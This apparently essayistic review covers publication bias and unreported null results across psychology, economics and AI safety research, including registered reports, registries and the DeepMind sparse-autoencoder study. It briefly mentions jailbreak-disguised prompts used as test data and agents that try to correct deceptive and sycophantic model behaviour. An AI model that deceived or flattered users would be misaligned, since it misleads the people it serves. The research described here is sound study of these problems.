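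Academic secrecy seems to be more about protecting promising work. Akcigit and Liu describe how Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, publishing an old paper every six months so that his colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release it in case someone else repaired it and took the prize. He was hiding a nearly successful approach, and any dead ends he had explored stayed hidden as a side effect.

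The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried the opposite approach in the Polymath Project, putting an unsolved problem on his blog and inviting anyone to work on it in public. According to Akcigit and Liu, 27 mathematicians contributed more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. The comments included mistakes and wrong turns as well as good ideas, so everyone could immediately see which approaches had failed.

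Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody having to repeat anyone else's failures. That may well have helped, but no second group worked on the same problem in secret for comparison, and 27 mathematicians with different skills might have solved it quickly for other reasons. Failures are also unusually easy to share in mathematics, because a mathematician can explain in a short comment why an approach doesn't work, and readers can check the argument. A chemist who reports a failed reaction has to describe the materials and conditions, and readers may still wonder whether the chemist made a mistake.

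## Reforms meant to bring null results into the open

Akcigit and Liu's payments for dead ends exist only in a model, but journals and registries have spent more than a decade trying to get researchers to report null results. Researchers in the TESS studies had never written up most of the missing null results, often because they expected journals to reject them. A reform that only changes how editors treat finished papers will therefore miss most of the file drawer.

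| Stage | Reform | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | Preregistration | Researchers publish their hypotheses and plans before collecting data | They can still shelve the result |
| Before the study | Registered report | A journal accepts the article before the results exist | Studies that nobody proposes to a journal |
| Write-up | Short report on a public registry | A summary replaces a full paper | Researchers still have to bother |
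| Write-up | Funder requirements | Unreported results can count against the next grant | Studies that need no grant |
| Publication | Journals and repositories that welcome null results | Authors have somewhere to send them | Authors still have to write them up |

### How a registered report works

In 1975 Martin Johnson suggested in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* that researchers write their article, without the data, before running the experiment, and begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the article whatever the results. Christopher Chambers independently introduced the modern version, the *registered report*, at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. Many other journals have adopted it since, including the *Journal of Development Economics*. *Nature* began publishing registered reports in 2023 and announced in May 2026 that it would extend them to all the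 fields it covers.

Reviewers read a registered report twice. At stage 1, the authors submit their research question, hypotheses, methods, sampling plan and analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. The journal then rejects the proposal, asks for changes or grants *in-principle acceptance*, which commits the journal to publishing the study if the authors follow the plan and meet basic quality standards.

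At stage 2, the authors submit the complete article. The *Registered Reports Guidelines* ask reviewers to check that the hypotheses are unchanged, that the authors followed the approved procedures, and that any extra analyses are sound. Reviewers also check that the data passed quality tests agreed in advance, such as positive controls, which look for an effect that is known to exist. If the experiment detected the known effect, a null result for the new one is informative, but otherwise the run failed. A null result alone is not a reason to reject the article.

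Reviewing and accepting a study before it is run removes the main excuse for shelving a null result, because the authors already know that a journal will publish it. It also makes null results more informative, since reviewers can ask for a larger sample before anyone has spent money on a small one.

The main drawback is delay, because researchers can't collect data until stage 1 is over. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a reviewing platform, tries to shorten the wait by having authors announce in advance when they will submit, so that editors can find reviewers.

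### Why registered reports find fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with standard articles. Results were positive in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports. Lee gives the sample sizes as 152 standard articles and 71 registered reports. In a sample of 71, chance could move the 44% by about 12 points either way, far less than the 52-point gap between the two groups.

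Researchers may, however, use registered reports to test riskier ideas. A promise to publish null results is worth more to a researcher who doubts the result will be positive than to one who is confident it will be. The first registered reports, which appeared in 2014, were also replications, and people often replicate findings because they doubt them. If so, some of the gap in positive results between registered reports and standard articles would exist even if researchers were perfectly honest in the standard articles.

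Schimmack's formula gives a rough limit on how much of the gap riskier hypotheses could explain. With 80% power, a 44% success rate means that about 48% of the ideas were wrong, which is plausible. But even if every idea in the standard articles was right, their success rate should have been only 80%, so riskier hypotheses could explain at most 36 of the 52 points between the two groups. If a fifth of the ideas in standard articles were wrong, the expected rate would be 65%, and riskier hypotheses would explain only 21 points.

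These limits depend on the 80% figure. But for riskier hypotheses to explain the whole gap, standard psychology articles would need at least 96% power, which the Open Science Collaboration's results make very hard to believe.

A more direct test is to compare registered reports with similar articles. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard articles. The registered reports still supported fewer of their hypotheses. Differences in the kind of article are therefore less likely to explain the gap, but matching can't account for how confident the researchers were when they started. O'Mahony concludes that the format seems to be working as intended, but that its causal effect has not been established. A journal could test that effect by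 offering in-principle acceptance to a random half of suitable proposals and tracking what happened to all of them.

O'Mahony also looked for *HARKing*, which means inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as the original one. Among 12 registered reports and 12 standard articles, O'Mahony found it only in the standard ones. The sample is tiny, but HARKing would help explain a 96% success rate, since a hypothesis written to fit the data can hardly fail.

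Registered reports and standard articles had similar citation rates, but within both groups, articles with more positive findings tended to have more citations. Other researchers may still overlook a null result even when its publication is guaranteed.

### Preregistration is a weaker promise

Ordinary preregistration fixes a study's plan but leaves the decision about publication until after the results are in. It makes p-hacking easier to catch, because readers can compare the article with the plan. But a researcher who gets a null result can still leave the study unpublished, with only its plan on the registry.

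Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications, a group that included registered reports, and in 79% of the others. This difference is much smaller than the one Scheel's team found for registered reports alone. The median effect size was 0.16 in the preregistered publications and 0.36 in the others.

In the census of political science, few preregistered articles reported only null results, though they were more likely to do so than other articles. Preregistration has spread quickly in the leading journals. According to Briggs and colleagues, authors now preregister nearly a third of statistical articles in the top three journals, while in other journals the share rose from almost nothing in 2015 to about 7% in 2023.

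Preregistered articles make up less than 3% of the sample, so it isn't surprising that this growth left the share of null-only articles unchanged. Without them, the share would be about 1.6% instead of 1.7%. Even if preregistration caused the whole difference, it was too rare to change the record much.

In the census, 6.3% of preregistered articles reported only null results. Even if every article were preregistered and matched that rate, the share would be far below the third or so of studies that the census team expects to find nothing. The team also cites a 2024 study by Brodeur and others that found little evidence that preregistration works unless researchers also write a clear analysis plan.

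Preregistration also creates a public list of studies that someone meant to run. A later researcher can see that a team planned the same experiment three years earlier and email them. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues could count missing results in economics only because authors had registered their hypotheses.

### Short reports on public registries

A registry of planned studies is much more useful if it also includes their results. In August 2021 the American Economic Association's registry held 3,845 projects that had passed their stated end date. Laitin, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting all results efficiently*, found that researchers had marked 1,598 of these as complete and posted results for 421, or 10.9% of the 3,845. The team also read a random sample of 30 entries with results. Nearly all mentioned a null result, but the team could link one to a hypothesis from the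 original plan in only 17% of those entries.

Laitin's team therefore proposed that researchers post a short summary of every result on the registry, whether or not they write a paper. The proposal, called RARE for "report all results efficiently", came out of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation. It starts with experiments and other studies whose hypotheses are already on a registry, regardless of who funded them.

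Registries would add a standard form for results, with space for the researcher's own interpretation. Researchers could then say whether a null result came from a small sample, a glitch in the procedure or a theory that was probably wrong. A later team needs to know this to decide whether to repeat the experiment. The entries would appear in search engines and have permanent identifiers so that others could cite them. Authors worried about a journal's rules could keep their results private for a while.

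Laitin's team wants several institutions to encourage researchers to use the form. Funders would ask applicants whether they had reported the results of earlier grants. Ethics boards would ask for a reporting plan before approving a study, on the grounds that volunteers take part because they expect to contribute to knowledge. Editors could take full reporting into account when deciding what to publish.

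Ethics boards matter because they can reach researchers whom funders can't. Even cheap online experiments on people generally need ethical approval. Many applicants whom Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) had turned down ran their studies anyway, and they left more null results unwritten than the funded researchers did.

Laitin's team expects the scheme to be voluntary at first, which is probably its weakest point, because busy researchers have little reason to fill in a form unless a rule is enforced. US health agencies can already fine institutions that fail to report trial results, but in 2021 the team knew of no institution that had paid such a fine. The agencies had by then passed up several billion dollars in possible penalties.

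Making the form easier to complete helps only a little. When Hoces de la Guardia's team filled in forms for authors on the same economics registry, most of the missing results stayed missing, even with an offer of money. But that experiment did not test the stronger incentives in the RARE proposal, which are the risks of losing a grant or ethical approval.

### Places to send a null result

Researchers who write up a null result can publish it in several places. Preprint servers publish papers without waiting for peer review, and by 2021 those on the Open Science Framework held more than 30,000 papers from 21 disciplines. Some journals also publish null results much more often than others. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published only 234 of the articles in the census of political science but 5% of the null-only ones. Another 11 journals had each published at least 100 statistical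 articles but no more than one null-only abstract.

Authors won't necessarily use the outlets available to them, and many respondents to the Springer Nature survey didn't know which journal to try. In September 2025, 43 authors called in *PLOS Biology* for changes that would make null and negative results public, so they evidently didn't think existing outlets had solved the problem.

Much of the work of publishing a null result falls on the author, who has to write, submit and revise the paper much like any other. If O'Mahony's citation figures are a guide, the author then gets less credit for it. A registry entry takes less work, but a hiring committee may also value it less.

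### The case against publishing everything

Publishing null results also takes up readers' time. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, ask what a journal should publish if its only aim is to help the public make good decisions and each article uses some of the public's limited attention.

In their model, the public starts with a belief about some quantity, such as the effect of a policy. A journal may then receive a study with an estimate and a standard error. If the journal publishes it, the public updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action. If not, the public takes the action it would have taken without the study. Publication is worthwhile if it improves the decision enough to justify the attention it takes.

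Suppose the public has to choose how much of something to do, and its loss grows with the square of its error. The journal should then publish an estimate $X$ with standard error $S$ if

$$|X - \mu_0| \geq \left(1 + \frac{S^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)\sqrt{c}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the effect the public expects, $\sigma_0$ is how uncertain it is, and $c$ is the cost of publication.

For example, suppose officials expect a tutoring programme to raise test scores by 0.5 standard deviations, give or take 0.2, and will fund it accordingly. If $\sqrt{c}$ is 0.2, a trial with a standard error of 0.1 is worth publishing when its estimate is at least 0.25 from the expected 0.5, meaning 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher.

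If the trial finds exactly 0.5, the result is five standard errors from zero and highly significant, but the journal should reject it because the officials would act the same way without it. If the trial finds zero, the journal should publish it because the officials would cut their spending. If a much weaker trial, with a standard error of 0.4, finds zero, the distance required for publication rises to 1.0, and the journal should reject it because the officials would barely change their minds.

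Frankel and Kasy sum up their rule as "do not publish null results", but by a null result they mean one that leaves the best decision unchanged. A statistically significant result can be null in this sense, and a finding of no effect can be far from null if people expected an effect. The rule does not support the usual filter of testing every result against zero at the same 5% threshold, whatever the decision.

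The decision can also be a simple yes or no. If a government won't start a job training scheme without evidence, the journal should publish only results good enough to persuade it to start. By the same logic, if the scheme is already running, the journal should publish only results bad enough to persuade the government to stop it.

### Why a precise null result can be worth publishing

Frankel and Kasy then add a second period, in which more evidence arrives and the public decides again. A null result that does not change the first decision may still be worth publishing, because it protects the public from being misled later.

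For example, suppose the public expects an effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and a precise study with a standard error of 0.2 also finds zero. Later, a small study with a standard error of 1 happens to find 1.5. If the journal published the precise study, the public's best estimate rises only to 0.06. If it didn't, the estimate rises to 0.75. If the first study's standard error had been 2 instead of 0.2, publishing it would have lowered that estimate only from 0.75 to 0.67.

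The benefit is greatest when the later evidence is moderately precise. Very precise evidence will correct the public's belief without help, and the public will mostly ignore very noisy evidence.

Frankel and Kasy also prove that, in this model, if publication depends in any way on the estimate, the published estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. For example, if the true effect is one standard error and journals publish only significant results, the average published estimate is about 2.5 times the true effect. Ordinary statistics stay valid only if journals ignore the findings when deciding what to publish, as they do with registered reports. Frankel and Kasy therefore describe a trade-off between informing decisions and keeping the statistics valid.

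Frankel and Kasy's model is less useful for studying wasted work. It assumes that studies arrive at a fixed rate whatever the journal does, so it counts no loss when a team repeats a hidden failure. It also leaves out researchers' incentives. But the decision in the model could just as well be whether to run an experiment. A laboratory that learns of a good null result may well choose a different experiment, in which case the finding passes Frankel and Kasy's own test by changing a reader's decision.

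Frankel and Kasy also say that, if publication had no cost, the best policy would be to publish every result, or even all the raw data. They suggest reading their rule as advice for leading journals, where space is scarce and articles get the most attention. A registry entry that people see only when they search for it takes almost no attention from other research. Journals could therefore reserve their pages for results that change decisions while registries hold the rest.

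### Language models and the cost of finding failures

Lee makes the related argument that the file drawer was a sensible response to limited reading time, because finding a record of someone else's failure often took more effort than running the experiment again. A language model can search and compare large numbers of such records in seconds, so this reason for leaving failures unpublished is now much weaker. In Frankel and Kasy's formula, $c$ falls towards zero and almost everything becomes worth publishing.

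Easier searching plausibly makes a null result more valuable to the next laboratory, but the author still has to write it up and gets little in return. Most of the TESS researchers who explained why they had dropped a null result were worried about getting it published, not about whether anyone would find it. Lee acknowledges that the paper doesn't solve this incentive problem.

Language models also make papers easier to write, which could help researchers report null results but gives reviewers more work. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. Lee doesn't want every failed attempt published, and thinks a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Each report would need a label to show whether the method was flawed, a sound experiment had found nothing, or nobody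 could tell which.

Lee has no data on whether any of this works, but proposes two experiments. The first would give language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask how likely each was to succeed. If the models had learned the literature's bias, they would be too optimistic about the trials that failed. The second would show the models records of related successes, failures or both, and measure whether their predictions improved.

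Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, is more worried about research done by software. Several "AI scientist" systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, write papers and use automated reviewers to choose which ideas to pursue. If the literature leaves out failed experiments, such a system may confidently propose a dead end, and can do so thousands of times before anyone checks.

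Chauhan measures the problem as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or would replicate. For psychology this is roughly 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. Each stage of an automated system then multiplies the bias. Chauhan uses factors of 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for reviewing, or about 2.2 combined.

These factors are assumptions based loosely on related studies, and Chauhan says they don't measure any working system, so the 2.2 illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it. The definition also requires every factor to be at least 1, so the calculation could never have shown a system reducing the bias. A system that searched trial registries and discounted lone positive results might reduce it.

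Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. In 2016, a large preregistered study across many laboratories found little support for it. A system that read only the earlier papers might still propose treatments based on the idea. But that study is published, so a better search would find it. No search can find a null result that nobody has reported, so Chauhan also calls for databases of null results that software can read.

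Neither paper tests how language models handle null results, but one study that Chauhan cites is a reason to be cautious about Lee's optimism. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, although these were already public. It was a small model, and newer ones may do better.

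## Unreported failures in AI alignment and safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. It is part of the broader field of AI safety, which also covers accidents and misuse. In a typical experiment, a researcher trains or tests a model with a new technique, measures whether the model behaves better, and then writes up the result or moves on. A technique that didn't help can go unreported as easily as a null result in psychology, and another team may then spend weeks trying it. This wasted effort is a separate problem from the risk that companies repeat each other's accidents.

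No count of unreported safety experiments has turned up, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one now. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that AI conferences and journals don't require researchers to register experiments in advance, so there is nothing like the TESS list to compare with the published papers. They also say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they don't measure this, and they are writing about AI in general.

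Existing counts of AI safety research cover published work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by a team at the Social Science Research Council, classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The study found none on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another or on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do.

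The three-company figures stop in July 2024, so they are mainly useful as history. Both counts also cover only published work, so they reveal little about failures. When a topic has no papers, the companies may never have tried it, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded without publishing. An outsider choosing a project would want to know which. Delaney and colleagues accept that leaving out unpublished research could be a significant limitation, and they tried to compensate by considering what each company stood to gain from each topic. That helps in guessing where unpublished work might exist, but not how it turned out.

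### What companies keep to themselves

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, argues that unpublished company research wastes effort. If companies don't share their work, each one needs its own copy of every research team. Researchers outside the companies have to guess what is going on inside, so they may repeat work that a company has already done, or avoid an obvious topic because they wrongly assume that a company is working on it. A count of repeated experiments would miss the neglected topics.

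The essay's evidence is mostly remarks by current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing work that focused mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads). The essay also cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind researchers face a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers told the essayist that the company doesn't publish everything, and one added that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

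The essayist thinks most of the unpublished work probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons. Researchers are short of time, companies set a high bar for papers, and engineering improvements often don't seem novel enough to write up. These reasons seem similar to those of the TESS researchers who got a null result and turned to other projects.

The essay also lists reasons a company might deliberately hoard safety research, such as wanting to be known as the only safe company or to have a head start when regulation tightens. Nearly all of these are reasons to hide a technique that works rather than one that failed, although a company might still hide a failure to slow down a rival, as drug firms do in Akcigit and Liu's model. The reason most relevant to negative results is the fear that a problem without a solution makes the company look bad. Negative results are often problems without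 solutions, and a former OpenAI policy researcher told the essayist that these are much harder to publish than problems with solutions.

Unreported failures cause more duplication when more teams have the same idea. Suppose three companies, one after another, consider testing the wrong idea from the ten-laboratory example with good experiments. Sharing results would prevent only the third company's attempt, because one null result isn't enough to stop the second. Sharing would prevent many more attempts if dozens of university groups and independent researchers were also going to try the idea, and they know the least about what companies have done.

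Some of the repetition would also be useful. The essay's author concedes that when outsiders openly repeat work a company has kept private, every other company can use the results, and that a different experimental set-up may show whether the finding holds elsewhere. This argument is stronger for unreported successes than for unreported failures.

The essay compares AI safety research with the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed workers about why companies don't share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One complained about the number of autonomous cars in the Bay Area that "just collect the same data over and over". This is first-hand testimony about duplicated work, but it concerns collecting data rather than repeating failed experiments.

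### Failures that researchers do describe

Some safety researchers publish their failures voluntarily. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (BorisTheBrave, 2025) lists projects that an independent researcher tried and abandoned during a sabbatical. It covers only those that "still have something to say", so even an author willing to admit failure leaves some out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a guide with about 800 links to the year's public work, also tracks approaches that didn't work. Both make failures easier to find, but only those that somebody has already mentioned in public.

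Failed replications are harder to find. One junior researcher complained online that several well-received safety papers were difficult to replicate, and that one popular result was mostly false and looked good only under a very specific evaluation. Checking a paper took 10 to 25 hours, and the researcher thought a small team costing about $200,000 a year could check most of the important ones. But when readers asked which paper was mostly false, the researcher didn't feel comfortable naming it, so anyone else who builds on it will have to spend the same hours finding out.

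A more experienced researcher replied that many papers "only sort of replicate", and that how much this matters depends on what the paper claimed. Another warned that a failed replication sometimes means the person repeating the work missed an important detail. A single failed replication from a beginner is therefore weak evidence. Five from different people would be much stronger evidence, but nobody can combine them if they go unreported.

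### A negative result that got out

The best-documented failure in recent safety research involves the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool for reading a model's internal features. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite this list using a few entries from a very large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original list from those entries. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a *latent*, would correspond to an idea that people recognize.

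Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how SAEs performed on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request was harmful. The researchers made the test difficult by disguising some harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

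The standard tool for this job is a *linear probe*, which learns from labeled examples how to weight each number in the activations, then adds the weighted numbers into a single score. The team expected a linear probe to do well on prompts similar to its training data. They thought an SAE might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that used only a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar ones and on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

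| Detector | Prompts similar to the training set | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One SAE latent | Much worse, and could not fit even the training set | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Close to perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | 0.002 below the probe on the originals | 0.048 below the probe on the originals |

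Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. If the figures in the last row are on the same scale, using the SAE's version of the activations raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The SAE had therefore lost information that the detector needed. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

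SAEs succeeded in one way, which probably made the rest of their results look worse. While inspecting the latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this pattern and others like it before training any detectors. Without the SAEs, the linear probe might have learned those patterns and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues admit this, though they think they could have found the patterns in other ways.

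The report contains both a negative result and a null result. SAE detectors did worse than a simple alternative on thousands of examples, which is good evidence that these SAEs are the wrong tool for this job. The team also tried several ways of training the SAEs on chat data and saw no clear difference between them, but suspects its test was too noisy to detect one. The report gives readers reason not to repeat the detection experiment, but it doesn't show that the training methods are equally good.

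Readers also questioned whether the comparison was fair. One commented that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that a person has already defined and labeled, while SAEs are meant to discover concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Smith and colleagues write that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win such a comparison. They also consider that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or that their SAEs may have missed some of the relevant ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against SAEs as detectors of known problems, but weaker evidence against them as tools for exploration.

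### Whether anyone changed course

Smith and colleagues say a single failed application wouldn't have been enough to change the team's plans. They were also persuaded by several other groups that had tested SAEs on practical tasks at about the same time. In the most thorough of these tests, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved on the best simpler method. Adding the probes didn't improve results under any of the difficult conditions they tried.

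Kantamneni and Engels nearly published a more positive result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a good alternative. For example, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token of a text, and on 19.6% when they used the whole text. The competing method was still using only the last token. When it used the whole text as well, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. A team that had stopped before this last comparison could have honestly published a misleading positive result, and other teams would have had a reason to build on it.

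Before 2025, little had been published to warn researchers that SAEs might not help on practical tasks. Those who reviewed the literature around then knew of only one paper that had found this. A useful result about simpler methods was also easy to miss. A reader of the DeepMind report recalled that in 2023 his group had found linear probes excellent at classifying, and an even simpler method (subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other) good at both classifying and steering a model. The group published this only as one figure in a longer paper about something else, and he now thinks it deserved its own paper. That paper would not have settled whether simple methods were better than SAEs, since his group hadn't tested SAEs and thought linear probes mostly relied on accidental patterns, but it might have led people to try simple methods earlier.

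The parallel SAE tests were not wasteful duplication. They used different tasks and ran at about the same time, so nobody had a finished result to share. The DeepMind report and the 113-dataset study also share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so the teams almost certainly knew of each other. Several seemingly independent failures in different settings were also what convinced DeepMind.

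Smith and colleagues at DeepMind said they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure success. It thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations without checking what the SAEs were good for, and that six months of this work had taught it little about whether SAEs would lead to a readable account of a model.

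There is little evidence from outside DeepMind. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a researcher describes committing fully to SAEs and then losing faith in the whole approach, but doesn't link the move to the DeepMind report. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, commented that people who had expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model should probably change their views a lot. He had always thought of SAEs as a fancy way of grouping activations, so he had less reason to change his mind.

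Research on SAEs continued with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper that tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The abstract mentions a growing number of negative results on practical tasks, up from a single paper a year or so earlier. Publicity for failures seems to have encouraged more skeptical tests of the same tool, but nobody has counted how many projects were dropped because of that publicity.

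### Why safety research may differ from psychology

The file drawer problem may do less damage in safety research than in the fields where researchers have studied it, for several reasons.

Many safety researchers know each other from training programmes, shared offices and discussion forums, and may hear about each other's failed experiments in conversation. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the closed-door essay said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". But the essayist doubts that this informal news reaches laboratories in China, and a newcomer working alone is unlikely to hear much of it. Researchers can also report failures in blog posts, which take much less work than papers. Smith and colleagues presented their results as a set of short pieces that they didn't think were a good fit for a paper, and those results might never have appeared in a field that only valued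 journal articles.

Another reason is that old null results may stop applying. Researchers replace the models they study every few months, and a technique that did nothing for a small model in 2024 might work on a more capable one in 2026. Suppose a good null result has lowered an idea's chance of being right from 30% to 8.3%, and that each new generation of models brings a one-in-four chance that the result no longer applies, which would return the idea to 30%. The idea's chance of being right then rises to 13.7% after one generation, 17.8% after two and 23.1% after four. By then more than two-thirds of the original drop has been reversed, and trying the idea again is sensible. The one-in-four figure is invented, but at any such rate a null result is most useful in the months after the experiment, when its owner is least likely to have written it up.

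A negative result should stay useful for longer if it explains what went wrong than if it only reports that a method failed on one model. DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose information when they reconstruct activations, which is a fault in the method and not a quirk of Gemma 2. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a model from another company and got the same result, and newer SAE designs were barely better than old ones.

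Small samples also make unpublished results less informative. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams observe that AI researchers can usually run as many trials as they like because they don't have to recruit volunteers, yet AI papers use widely varying sample sizes or don't state them. If unpublished safety experiments are no better, many of their null results are like those from the 35%-power laboratories, where it takes about four to provide as much evidence as one from a well-powered experiment.

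Some findings could help people misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability results relatively unproblematic to publish but think some work on defending models against attacks is safer to withhold. A report that a popular jailbreak defense doesn't work would save other defenders months, but it would also show attackers which weakness to exploit. Private channels exist for such findings. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for making models safer, so it probably wouldn't cover methods that failed.

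### A registry for safety experiments

AI alignment and safety researchers could use remedies that other fields have tried. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher considers a venue that accepts negative and neutral results, linked to a register where researchers submit their plans in advance. The venue could guarantee publication, as with registered reports. Scher hoped this would prevent redundant work. A complete record might also help automated researchers forecast how AI systems will behave, since they could read thousands of small studies that no person would have time for.

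But Scher ends up arguing against the idea. Other people learn almost nothing from a failed project unless they trust the person who ran it, so the register would need reviewers, and the best reviewers probably have better things to do. It would also leave out private research. Writing up a failure for a venue that nobody respects may not be worth an author's time, and if most researchers didn't take part, the register wouldn't be worth using.

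Scher also raises two problems specific to this kind of research. If researchers left dangerous topics out of the register, the gaps would show a novice where to look. Scher isn't convinced, because the same argument would count against any clear overview of the field. Registering a plan could also pressure researchers to publish a result that turned out to be dangerous, and withholding the result might itself reveal something about it.

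A register might improve people's choice of projects by stopping everyone from trying the same bad idea first, or worsen it by drawing them towards whatever others had already registered. The ten-laboratory example shows only the benefit because the laboratories have just one idea to choose from.

Scher concludes that the register "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its cost and the odds of success, and suggests cheaper measures. Respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The DeepMind report is close to the first measure. A well-known team admitted it was disappointed with a popular tool, and the forum's moderators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results. Publishing seems to have done the team little harm, although DeepMind's researchers have secure jobs and established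 reputations. A student whose only project has failed is in a weaker position, and would benefit more from a small grant than from seeing a well-known team report its own failure.

A new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research probably won't help much at first, because its organizers plan to start with conceptual and theoretical work and don't yet intend to publish replications of experiments. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental design, one organizer replied that this was probably a low priority, but left the decision to the future editorial board. He expected foundational research to suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics. That expectation is reasonable for mathematical proofs, but much of safety research consists of experiments on models. Researchers can submit negative results elsewhere. A leading machine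 learning conference accepted the 113-dataset study, but that study was large and careful, and few abandoned projects would meet the same standard.

### Machines that fail hundreds of times

Automation changes how much work it takes to run experiments and write them up. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which AI agents did the research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception or *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and receive a score from a separate program. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

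This is close to the ten-laboratory example with full disclosure. Every result and its code went onto a forum that all five agents could read, so that they would build on each other's work and not duplicate it. When Chen and colleagues ran the sycophancy task without the forum, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with it.

That is the only experiment in this area that measures the value of sharing results, and its evidence is weak. Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. The complete system scored 23.3% in the forum comparison but 29.4% in another comparison, where removing the agents' review of earlier literature cut the score to 20.7%. The difference between the two complete-system scores is as large as the forum's apparent benefit, so unless the two comparisons were set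 up differently, chance alone could explain that benefit. The forum also carried both successes and failures, so the experiment can't show which helped.

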